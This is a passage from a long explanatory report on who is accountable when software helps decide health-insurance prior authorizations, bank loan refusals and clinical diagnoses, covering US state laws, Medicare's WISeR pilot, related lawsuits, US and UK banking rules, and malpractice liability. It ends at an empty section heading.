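California's law came first. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares the four that followed. A "clinical peer" is, roughly, a clinician qualified in the same field as the doctor who made the request.

| Law | In force | What has to happen before a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | A licensed physician or other competent health professional considers the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances |
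| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | A licensed physician or health professional reviews the same three things; the insurer must not rely solely on AI |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the decision; AI must not be the sole basis for it |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified person conducts a review in which a clinical peer takes part; AI must not supersede the peer's judgement |
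| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | The person deciding exercises independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

Suppose an insurer's physician signs 60 refusals an hour. For each one, she reads the software's two-line summary and recommendation but never opens the patient's records.

Iowa's wording might not cover a reviewer who agrees with the software without opening the patient's history. The insurer could argue that her agreement was a second basis for the decision, so AI was not the sole one. In Georgia, it could argue that a clinical peer took part and that nothing superseded her judgement, since she agreed with the software. Utah's wording clearly forbids what she does, but a regulator would have to prove that she formed no judgement of her own. In California and Washington, she has broken the law by ignoring the patient's history, and the insurer's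 computer logs may show that she never opened it.

A requirement to review specific items is therefore easier to enforce than a duty to think independently, but it is also easier to satisfy with little effort. A physician who opens every record, skims it and always follows the software could claim to have met the California and Washington requirements. Utah's wording is better suited to preventing this kind of review.

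Two Pennsylvania bills described by Mondaq would require a healthcare provider to review the patient's records, exercise judgement independent of the AI's recommendation and document the assessment, which a regulator could then check. An Oklahoma bill, still pending in July, would require a "qualified human professional" to review each decision but would not stop that person from relying on the software, so a physician handling 60 refusals an hour might well comply.

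Washington will also require insurers to report the percentage of their refusals made with the help of AI. That would help the state's insurance commissioner choose which companies to audit, but it doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

These laws do not protect everyone with health insurance in those states. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating employer plans in which the employer pays the claims itself, and Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare. Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans to have a physician or other appropriate professional review a refusal based on medical necessity.

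### How a request reaches the clinician

Suppose a clinic requests a steroid injection for a patient's back pain. The insurer pays if the pain has lasted four weeks, a scan shows the cause and physiotherapy has not helped. The clinic uploads 40 pages of records, and software searches them for these three facts. If it finds all three, it approves the request within seconds.

This time, the only mention of physiotherapy is in a scanned letter. The software can't read it, so it sends the request to a clinician. The first thing she sees may be the line "physiotherapy: not documented", perhaps with a draft refusal underneath. She can accept that or search 40 pages for something the software has marked as missing.

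In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners raises the main objection to insurers' one-way automation, in which software can approve requests but only humans can refuse them. She accepts that AI does not issue the denials, but says that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway" and what condition the files are in when a clinician sees them. Doctors often can't tell what would have earned an automatic approval, because insurers treat their criteria as trade secrets. Ensemble handles billing for hospitals and doctors, whose income depends on approvals, but the problem Sutter describes exists whatever her motives.

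The harm depends on how well the clinicians correct the software. If it wrongly sends them 50 requests that meet every criterion and they approve all 50, the patients' treatment is only delayed. If they follow the summary and refuse ten, those patients are denied treatment that would have been approved automatically if the software had read the letter. An insurer could measure the summary's effect on refusals by hiding it in a random half of the files and comparing the refusal rates.

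None of the five laws directly regulates which cases the software sends to a person. But California forbids software to delay care on grounds of medical necessity, and Iowa forbids using AI as the sole basis for a delay. A patient whose request sat in a queue because of an unreadable letter could try to rely on these rules. The insurer would probably answer that waiting for a legally required review is not a decision to delay.

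UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, and Cigna and Aetna say they never use it to deny claims or care. The insurers say they use it to make administrative work more efficient. This argument has some merit, because when a request is approved in seconds, the patient does not have to wait and no clinician has to read it. Sutter's company works with a national insurer on radiology requests that neither side handles manually. Answers come back within an hour, and she reports a 92% success rate.

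Even when software quickly approves most requests, many of those left for human reviewers may also deserve approval. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata Health, which reviews requests for Medicare in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. Suppose the data support approval for 800 of 1,000 requests. The software approves 704 at once and sends the other 96 to a clinician, along with the 200 that lack support. About a third of the requests she reviews then deserve approval, so she would be wrong to assume that a request is weak because it reached her.

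### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections into the spine (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

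CMS had reason to worry about some of these services. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF, a health policy organisation, which analysed spending on skin substitutes, used by doctors on wounds that won't heal. Average spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of spending on the services in the pilot.

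A private company handles the reviews in each state. *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes the steps. A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Approval in advance normally leads to payment. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If Medicare then denies the claim, she can appeal. CMS says that licensed clinicians make the final decision on every refusal.

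The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, whereas the contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) puts the share at up to 20%, while *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25%. The newsletter also reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

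CMS tried to limit that incentive. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and that poor quality scores reduce its pay. The first safeguard has no effect when nobody appeals a wrong refusal.

### Delays, errors and the agency's answer

CMS requires an answer within three days for routine requests and one day for urgent ones. At the University of Washington's hospitals, answers took 15 to 20 days in April, according to a report by the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Almost 100 patients at these hospitals were waiting for spinal injections. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that had taken about two weeks to arrange now took four to eight weeks. Neither source is neutral, since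 Cantwell opposes the pilot and hospitals earn money from these procedures. However, CMS's own letters to its contractors describe similar problems.

Her report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. A WISeR reviewer refused his injection on 4 March, and he could not drive or leave the house. His clinic appealed and won approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He could walk again after the injection.

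Some refusals contradicted the file. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that a refusal cited numbness although he had documented four times that the patient had none. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspected that AI had garbled or invented the details. Friese said he had not heard of any such errors, and a hurried person could have made the same mistakes. But if the companies followed CMS's rule, a clinician approved both refusals, so human review failed to catch the errors, whether AI or a person made them.

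Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, replied that it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". He said the companies were clearing a backlog of payments and that CMS would use the feedback to help doctors understand the process, but he did not say how the errors had happened.

CMS had already been pressing its contractors in private. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records and released the first thousand pages in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes them. A second batch in October contained letters to four of the six companies. Hanson reports that by 6 February the New Jersey company, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. In March CMS asked the Washington company,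 Virtix Health, about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems and said they had not affected clinical review.

Most of the failures described in these letters are administrative, such as late letters and a portal that did not open on time. They are good evidence of a rushed start but weak evidence about the software's medical judgement. EFF nevertheless concludes that "having a human in the loop is probably not enough" to protect patients, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) calls for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

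Terzo also reports that, according to the records, two of the companies refused 5,944 requests in three months. The refusal rate cannot be calculated without the total number of requests.

The pilot has reduced the use of these services. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country in a research letter in *JAMA*, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). In the first half of 2026, use of spinal steroid injections was 15.0% lower than the comparison predicted, and use of the other services was 19.5% lower. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the fall may have come from doctors no longer requesting approval, rather than from refusals. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets regular injections for back pain,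 told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for them.

In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December, which gives opponents in Congress another chance to stop it.

### The nH Predict and PxDx lawsuits

Two lawsuits filed in 2023 dispute whether clinicians were really involved in coverage decisions. One concerns nH Predict, software from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for Medicare Advantage members' care against their doctors' advice, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care and that clinicians decide coverage using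 Medicare's criteria.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue.

Cigna's PxDx checks whether Cigna covers a test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. Unlike prior authorization, it checks bills after treatment, but it raises the same question about the reviewer. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica based these figures on internal company documents, and the court rulings described here do not establish them. Patients in California then sued, alleging that doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the files. Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting technology that speeds up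 payment for low-cost tests, and that it cannot deny care because the patient has already had it.

A federal judge in California let part of that case continue in March 2025. At this stage of a lawsuit, judges assume the factual allegations are true and decide whether the conduct they describe would break the law. Neither ruling found that software had refused anyone's claim. Court records would show any later decisions in these cases.

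Both cases depend partly on the insurers' documents, which said that clinicians would make the decisions. An insurer that promises that a physician will decide may therefore have to show that one did, even in a state with no law on AI.

### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

The nH Predict complaint alleges that the software is wrong 90% of the time, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both figures are right, members appealed about 20 of every 10,000 refusals and won about 18 of those appeals, and nobody re-examined the other 9,980 refusals.

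Appeals are more common across Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2024 the plans refused 4.1 million requests, according to figures linked in Terzo's article. Patients or their doctors appealed one in ten of these refusals, or roughly 410,000, and won four in five of those appeals. Roughly 330,000 refusals, or 8% of the total, were therefore reversed.

Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal was rightly refused, we can tell from the appeal figures alone only that the error rate was between 8% and 98%. It would be 8% if all the refusals that nobody appealed were correct, and 98% if they were all wrong.

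The true rate is probably below 80%, because doctors are more likely to spend time on appeals they expect to win. But many people with strong cases may never appeal, for example because they are too ill. A reversal also doesn't always show that the first reviewer was wrong. If the clinic forgot to send a scan and included it with the appeal, both decisions may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

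An insurer could estimate the error rate by having independent clinicians re-examine a sample of refusals, whether or not anyone had appealed. The clinicians should record whether the reviewer overlooked information in the file or the clinic left it out, because the first problem calls for better review and the second for a clearer request form.

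## Who is accountable in a bank

Several parties contribute to a bank's decision to refuse a loan. A credit bureau supplies the data, a developer builds the model, someone sets the cut-off that sends the file to a loan officer, and the officer makes the final decision. The bank can defend a contested refusal by saying that the officer made the final decision, as insurers say of clinicians. But if the refusal was wrong, each party can blame another, so the bank needs to settle beforehand who is accountable for each step.

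A bank's employees answer to the bank, which can retrain or discipline them. The bank answers to its customers, who can complain or sue, and to its banking supervisor, which can inspect and penalise it. Meeting one of these duties does not meet the others. For example, a bank may test its models to the supervisor's satisfaction and still give a refused applicant a useless explanation.

| Role | Answers for | Answers mainly to | Record to keep |
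|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, such as a credit bureau | Accurate data and prompt corrections | Customer, its own regulator, and the bank under contract | Source and date of each entry; disputes and their results |
| Model developer | A model that suits its purpose | The bank | Purpose, training data, assumptions, known weaknesses |
| Model validator | An independent test of the model | The bank; supervisors may read the results | Tests, faults found, and whether anyone fixed them |
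| Owner of the cut-off | Which cases the software settles and which go to a reviewer | The bank | Every change, with its date, reasons and expected errors |
| Reviewer | Her decision on each file | The bank | Recommendation, documents opened, decision and reason |
| Executive in charge | The whole process, including reviewers' time and authority | The bank; in the UK, also the supervisor in person | Reports received, questions asked, action taken |
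| Board | How much risk the bank accepts, and whether executives control it | Supervisor and shareholders | Approved limits, reports on outcomes, minutes |

Neither US nor UK rules set out exactly these seven roles. In a small bank, one person may hold several of them, but nobody should validate a model they built, because they have a reason to pass it.

The easiest role to forget is that of the person responsible for the cut-off for automatic approval. If a sales manager raises it from a 3% risk of default to 4% to meet a quarterly target, the model does not change, so the validator has nothing new to test, and the reviewers notice only that they have fewer files to read. No one has to justify the extra defaults unless the bank has made someone responsible for the cut-off.

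### The US guidance on models

On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, supersedes a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models.

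To validate a model, a bank examines its design, compares its predictions with what happened, and monitors it as customers and markets change. Validation normally starts before the bank first uses the model. A bank that needs a model urgently can use it before validating it, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

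The same principles apply to a model the bank buys. The supplier may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still learn how the model works, check its accuracy for itself and document any adjustments. For a bureau score, it could use data on its own borrowers to run the calibration check described earlier.

SR 26-2 does not mention overrides. Its closest remark is that good documentation helps a bank track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". The 2011 letter, SR 11-7, told banks to examine why staff overrode a model and how those overrides turned out, and warned that frequent or consistently successful overrides often meant the model needed revising. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Banks can still track overrides, but a manager who wants to do so can no longer cite SR 11-7 as current guidance.

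The regulators left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, because they considered both new and changing fast. They also excluded software that only follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A machine-learning model that estimates default risk is therefore covered, but a language model that summarises an applicant's bank statements for the reviewer is not, although a bad summary could just as easily lead to a wrong refusal. The bank has to cover the language model through its general risk management. In April the OCC said that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

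The guidance sets no enforceable standard, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. This flexibility makes sense for a bank with three simple models, which does not need the procedures of a bank with 300. But it also weakens the position of a validator who has found a fault and is arguing with a manager who wants to launch the product soon.

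Many of the responsibilities in the table above remain unassigned. SR 26-2 advises banks to name the people responsible for developing, validating and monitoring a model. It gives no duties to the person who reads the file and never mentions the bank's board or senior management, to whom SR 11-7 had given overall responsibility. The FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a checklist that predates the new guidance, had examiners check whether a bank's policies require enough information to reach the board or a committee. Directors still have their general legal duties, but a US bank has to decide for itself who is responsible for the cut-off and who is responsible for the reviewers.

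### The reasons a US lender owes

Duties to the customer are firmer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. These duties apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

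The regulation's official commentary also covers hybrid decisions. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons given must come from the factors in the score. If the applicant passed the score and a person then refused her, the reasons must come from what that person considered. If her score fell into a "gray band" (the review band) and a person refused her after looking at the file, the reasons must come from both. A lender that uses a review band therefore has to record why the reviewer refused, or it can't write an accurate notice.

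The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. A lender could not excuse itself by saying its model was too complicated to explain, and it could not tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if that was not the real one. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has since changed its approach to fair lending, so a lender should check the current status of both circulars before relying on them. The duty to give reasons remains without the circulars, which only interpreted it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists the 2026 amendments, which concern other parts of the regulation.

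### Unequal effects after July 2026

The amendments' largest change concerns disparate impact, the unequal effect of a rule that treats everyone alike. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, and this excludes Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. Under Regulation B's old effects test, the bank could be liable even if it had not meant to discriminate. It would have had to show that the rule met a legitimate business need, and could still lose if a less harmful rule would have worked as well.

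Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create disparate-impact liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

The CFPB's legal argument rests on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the laws on age discrimination in employment and on housing. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* explains that the CFPB finds no comparable language about effects in the Act, and notes that the original regulation relied only on the Act's legislative history. The White House made a policy argument in a 2025 order against disparate-impact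 liability, saying that it pushes businesses to take race into account to avoid lawsuits.

The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, argues the opposite in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. It says Congress, the courts and regulators, including the CFPB under three earlier administrations, accepted such claims for 50 years. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation is unclear, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

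Other laws still allow these claims. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and some states have their own rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) cites New Jersey as an example. The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans, most car loans and some business lending. A bank that lends nationally would be unwise to stop comparing refusal rates between groups, because the housing law still covers its mortgages and state law still covers some of its personal loans.

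Treating similar applicants differently because of race or sex is still illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If reviewers overturn the machine's refusals more often for men than for women with similar applications, as in the example in the lending section, the bank may have a legal problem that the 2026 rule does not remove. For loans not covered by the housing and state laws, reviewers' overrides may now create more legal risk than a model that never uses race or sex, which is another reason to record the overrides.

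### The UK's senior managers

British regulators can also hold an individual executive responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager in a bank has a statement of responsibilities setting out what she is in charge of. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can penalise her personally if it proves that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

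Suppose the executive in charge of lending receives a monthly report showing that analysts confirm 99.8% of recommended refusals, most of them in under a minute. If she has someone re-read a sample of files and then gives the analysts more time, she has evidence that she took reasonable steps. The report becomes evidence against her if she files it unread, and never having asked for one would be only slightly easier to defend.

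The regime has no senior manager specifically for AI, and the regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it did not need one. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Senior managers liable under UK regulatory regime decisions made AI*, many firms are likely to give responsibility for AI to the chief of operations, who normally runs technology but often has no say over who gets a loan. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA, in its October 2026 guide to good and poor practice, considers it good practice for senior managers to answer for AI in their own business areas, from the design stage onwards. They need not be technical experts, but they have to understand enough to question what they are told. The board sets the overall strategy and the level of risk, and should receive regular information about outcomes.

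Under this approach, the head of lending is accountable for the cut-offs and the review, and the chief of operations is accountable for the system's reliability. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review* expects most or all senior managers to have some responsibility for overseeing AI, and advises boards to include it in those managers' statements of responsibilities. If two statements cover the credit model, the bank should also say who can switch the model off.

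Some lawyers want more certainty. In January, Davidson's *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (2026) reported calls for the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures. The October guide contains 20 short case studies but creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). A month later, Rundle complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guide does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

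Financial firms disagree about how the rules should be clarified. TheCityUK, which represents UK financial firms, reported in *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* that its members wanted clarity about how the rules apply when technology suppliers are unregulated. Some favoured non-binding examples, while others wanted any clarification to address a defined problem with evidence behind it. A fixed list of steps would protect managers better, but a manager who completed it could then ignore a fault it did not mention.

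### The Consumer Duty

The bank's own responsibility to British customers comes partly from the Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in 2023. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including by avoiding foreseeable harm. Refusing a customer a loan she can't repay may be the best outcome for her. But the bank should know whether its process wrongly refuses particular kinds of customer, and whether those customers understand how to challenge a refusal.

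Neither buying the software nor adding a reviewer transfers this responsibility. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that manual review can give firms false comfort while faults in the model remain. Mondaq adds that a firm relying on people to prevent bad results should consider whether to change the model or how it uses it. For example, if analysts correct the same mistake in 50 files a month, the bank should ask the developer to fix it. This is close to the advice about overrides that the US regulators dropped.

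The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance. The FCA cites as a good example a firm that had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses of AI before launch. Such a panel can question whether a lender should use certain data at all.

### When nobody acts in each decision

Most of these arrangements rely on a person being able to step in. The FCA's Mills Review predicts that AI systems will increasingly start transactions and carry out decisions within limits that people have agreed beforehand. One of its seven recommendations is to monitor this transition and adapt the rules.

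If a bank removes the reviewer, nobody can be named as having approved a particular loan, but the bank can still identify who chose the limits, who tested them and who was watching the results. The "reasonable steps" test can still be applied, because it concerns how a manager ran her area and does not require her to have seen each decision. A manager responsible for 10,000 automatic decisions a day could show that she had set a maximum loan size, arranged for people to check a random sample, and stopped the system when errors rose.

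Deciding how much error a manager may accept is harder. If she thinks the FCA will blame her for any automated mistake, she has a reason to keep reviewers who sign off on every decision, because their signatures make her look careful.

The FCA says it is already building six of the seven recommendations into its work, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports. It also plans a framework with industry and AI companies to cover whose authority an AI agent acts under and who is accountable for what it does. According to Mondaq, the FCA has not said what form the framework will take.

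### A wrong score, confirmed in a minute

Suppose a credit bureau has recorded a stranger's unpaid debt of 4,000 under a customer's name. She applies for a personal loan of 10,000, and her score falls in the range that goes to human review. The software recommends refusal, and an analyst confirms it after one minute.

The model worked as its developer intended with the data it received, so the validator's tests would probably not reveal the mistake. The analyst might have caught it if the debt was registered at an address where the customer had never lived. But if her targets allow one minute per file, the executive who approved them is more accountable than she is.

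**Explaining.** In the US, the lender must give specific reasons for the refusal. Since the score fell in the middle band, these must include the factors that lowered it and whatever the analyst relied on. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau and tell the customer that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute it. In the UK, if the lender refused because of a bureau's information, it must tell her so and name the bureau. British credit law does not require a list of reasons like Regulation B's. Data protection law requires more if the analyst's minute does not count as meaningful involvement.

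When an applicant who was refused credit disputes a debt on her credit report, a US credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete the debt if it can't verify it. She can ask the bureau to notify lenders that recently received the report, but federal law does not oblige the lender that refused her to reconsider, so she may have to apply again. In the UK, she can ask the bureau to correct the record, and it generally has to tell the lenders that received the data. If the refusal counts as solely automated, she can also contest it and have a person review it. Otherwise, she can complain to the bank.

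**Compensating.** If she borrows the 10,000 elsewhere at a rate five percentage points higher, the mistake costs her nearly 500 in the first year. A US bureau owes her damages if it failed to follow reasonable procedures to keep its files accurate, or did not investigate her dispute properly. She has to prove this, but can recover her lawyer's fees if she wins. The lender probably owes her nothing if it relied on the report in good faith and sent an accurate notice. In the UK, she can complain to the bank and the bureau, then take either complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can award compensation. She would still have to persuade the Ombudsman that the firm had treated her unfairly, and evidence of how long the analyst spent on her file may help her do so.

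**Reporting.** Neither Britain nor the US generally requires a bank to report a single wrong refusal to its supervisor, although a British bank includes any complaint in the totals it sends to the FCA. That changes in Britain if the bureau has mixed up 3,000 customers' files, because a bank must tell the FCA about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. According to Legal 500, the FCA has also confirmed that its major-incident reporting rules will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. In the US, SR 26-2 creates no duty to report the problem, but the bank could face action if it knew about the errors and kept using the scores.

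In both countries, someone has to notice that the refusals share a cause. The analyst sees one file, and the complaints team sees only the customers who complain. The executive in charge needs a report that combines their information, and someone whose job is to send the errors back to the bureau.

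## Who is accountable in healthcare

A wrong loan decision usually costs someone money, but a wrong clinical decision can injure or kill a patient. Compensation for the injury depends mainly on negligence law. In the US, a patient who sues a clinician must show that each of three things is more likely than not: the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, the clinician breached it, and the breach injured the patient.

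### The standard of care

The standard of care is what a competent clinician in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. A bad result does not prove negligence. If most competent radiologists would have missed a tiny bleed on a brain scan, a radiologist who missed it met the standard, even though the patient was harmed.

In US malpractice trials, a jury of ordinary people usually decides whether the doctor is liable after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often determine the outcome, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026).

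Following established practice protects clinicians from liability, and many US courts also accept a treatment that only a respectable minority of doctors would choose. A doctor who ignores new software and treats patients in the usual way is therefore fairly safe for now, but that could change if most of her colleagues come to rely on the software. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent for not using an accurate tool that would have prevented an error. The change will probably come one tool at a time, because the accuracy of software that reads eye photographs is no reason to trust a program that recommends drug doses.

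### The hospital, the developer and the insurer

A hospital generally has to pay for the negligence of clinicians it employs. Many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors, but the hospital may still be liable if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient relied on that impression. The hospital may also be negligent itself, for example if it bought software without checking how well the product worked.

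A developer can be liable for careless design or testing. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a developer that fails to keep its test data separate from its training data, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. US product liability law can also make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. But courts have mostly hesitated to apply it to healthcare software, because they assume the physician makes the final decision. Adding a human reviewer can therefore protect the developer from liability, even if the reviewer catches none of the software's errors.

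A hospital needs to know whether its malpractice insurance covers cases that no human reviews. A health insurer that refuses to pay for treatment faces the separate disputes described earlier.

The table applies these general principles to the five designs, which US courts have not yet ruled on.

| Design | Clinician | Hospital or clinic | Developer | Question for the malpractice insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
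| Recommendation | Her decision in every case | Employed clinicians; choice of software | Faulty advice, though it can point to her review | Does the policy cover decisions made with AI advice? |
| Triage | The cases she reads | The cut-off, and cases nobody reads | Wrong scores | Does it cover unread cases? |
| One-way automation | The answers she confirms | The choice of which answers go unchecked | Wrong automatic answers | Does it cover automatic answers? |
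| Review after the decision | The cases patients contest | Telling patients how to ask for a review | Wrong first decisions | Does it cover harm that occurs before a review? |
| Sampled review | The sampled cases | Acting on errors the sample reveals | Wrong decisions, sampled or not | Does it cover errors the hospital knew about? |

### Four cases

**The AI is right and the clinician overrides it.** Software flags a bleed on a stroke patient's brain scan, but the radiologist sees nothing wrong and clears the scan, and the patient suffers brain damage. The patient's lawyer can use the flag as evidence that the bleed was visible and that the radiologist was warned, though it does not prove negligence, since the software also raises false alarms. With treatment advice, the legal outcome depends on whether the software recommended the usual treatment. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation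 of the usual treatment is in a weak position. A doctor who rejects an unusual treatment and gives the usual one is normally safe, even if the unusual one would have worked better.

Suppose software wrongly recommends an unusual dose of chemotherapy, the oncologist prescribes it, and the patient is harmed. Under traditional negligence rules, the oncologist is probably liable, because she departed from the standard of care and the software's advice does not excuse her. If the wrong advice had matched usual practice, she would probably not be liable. The patient could also sue the developer.

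If the software and the radiologist both clear a scan that shows a bleed, the main question is whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. The software's all-clear suggests that the bleed was hard to see, but this is weak evidence if the software often misses bleeds that radiologists find.

If software clears a mammogram that no radiologist reads, and the woman finds a lump a year later, she has no radiologist's reading to challenge. She has to argue that the hospital was negligent in adopting the design or choosing the cut-off, or that the software was defective. The hospital may answer that the design finds more cancers overall than its old one did. That could be true and a good defence, but it would leave her with a late diagnosis and no compensation.

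### How little the courts have decided

As of 2024, no reported US decision had directly addressed liability for AI in healthcare, and Tacconelli and colleagues still noted a shortage of such cases in September 2026. Most malpractice claims end in private settlements, and those that reach court can take years.

The closest US precedents involve ordinary medical devices. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared as substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred state-law claims about the safety of a catheter that had passed the FDA's much stricter premarket approval. Most AI devices have reached the market through the equivalence route, so *Riegel* does not protect their makers.

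In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), New Mexico's Court of Appeals held that a hospital was not automatically liable for a defective jaw implant chosen by the treating doctor. The court left open how far the hospital should have investigated the implants' safety. A hospital that buys diagnostic software faces the same uncertainty.

### What mock jurors decided

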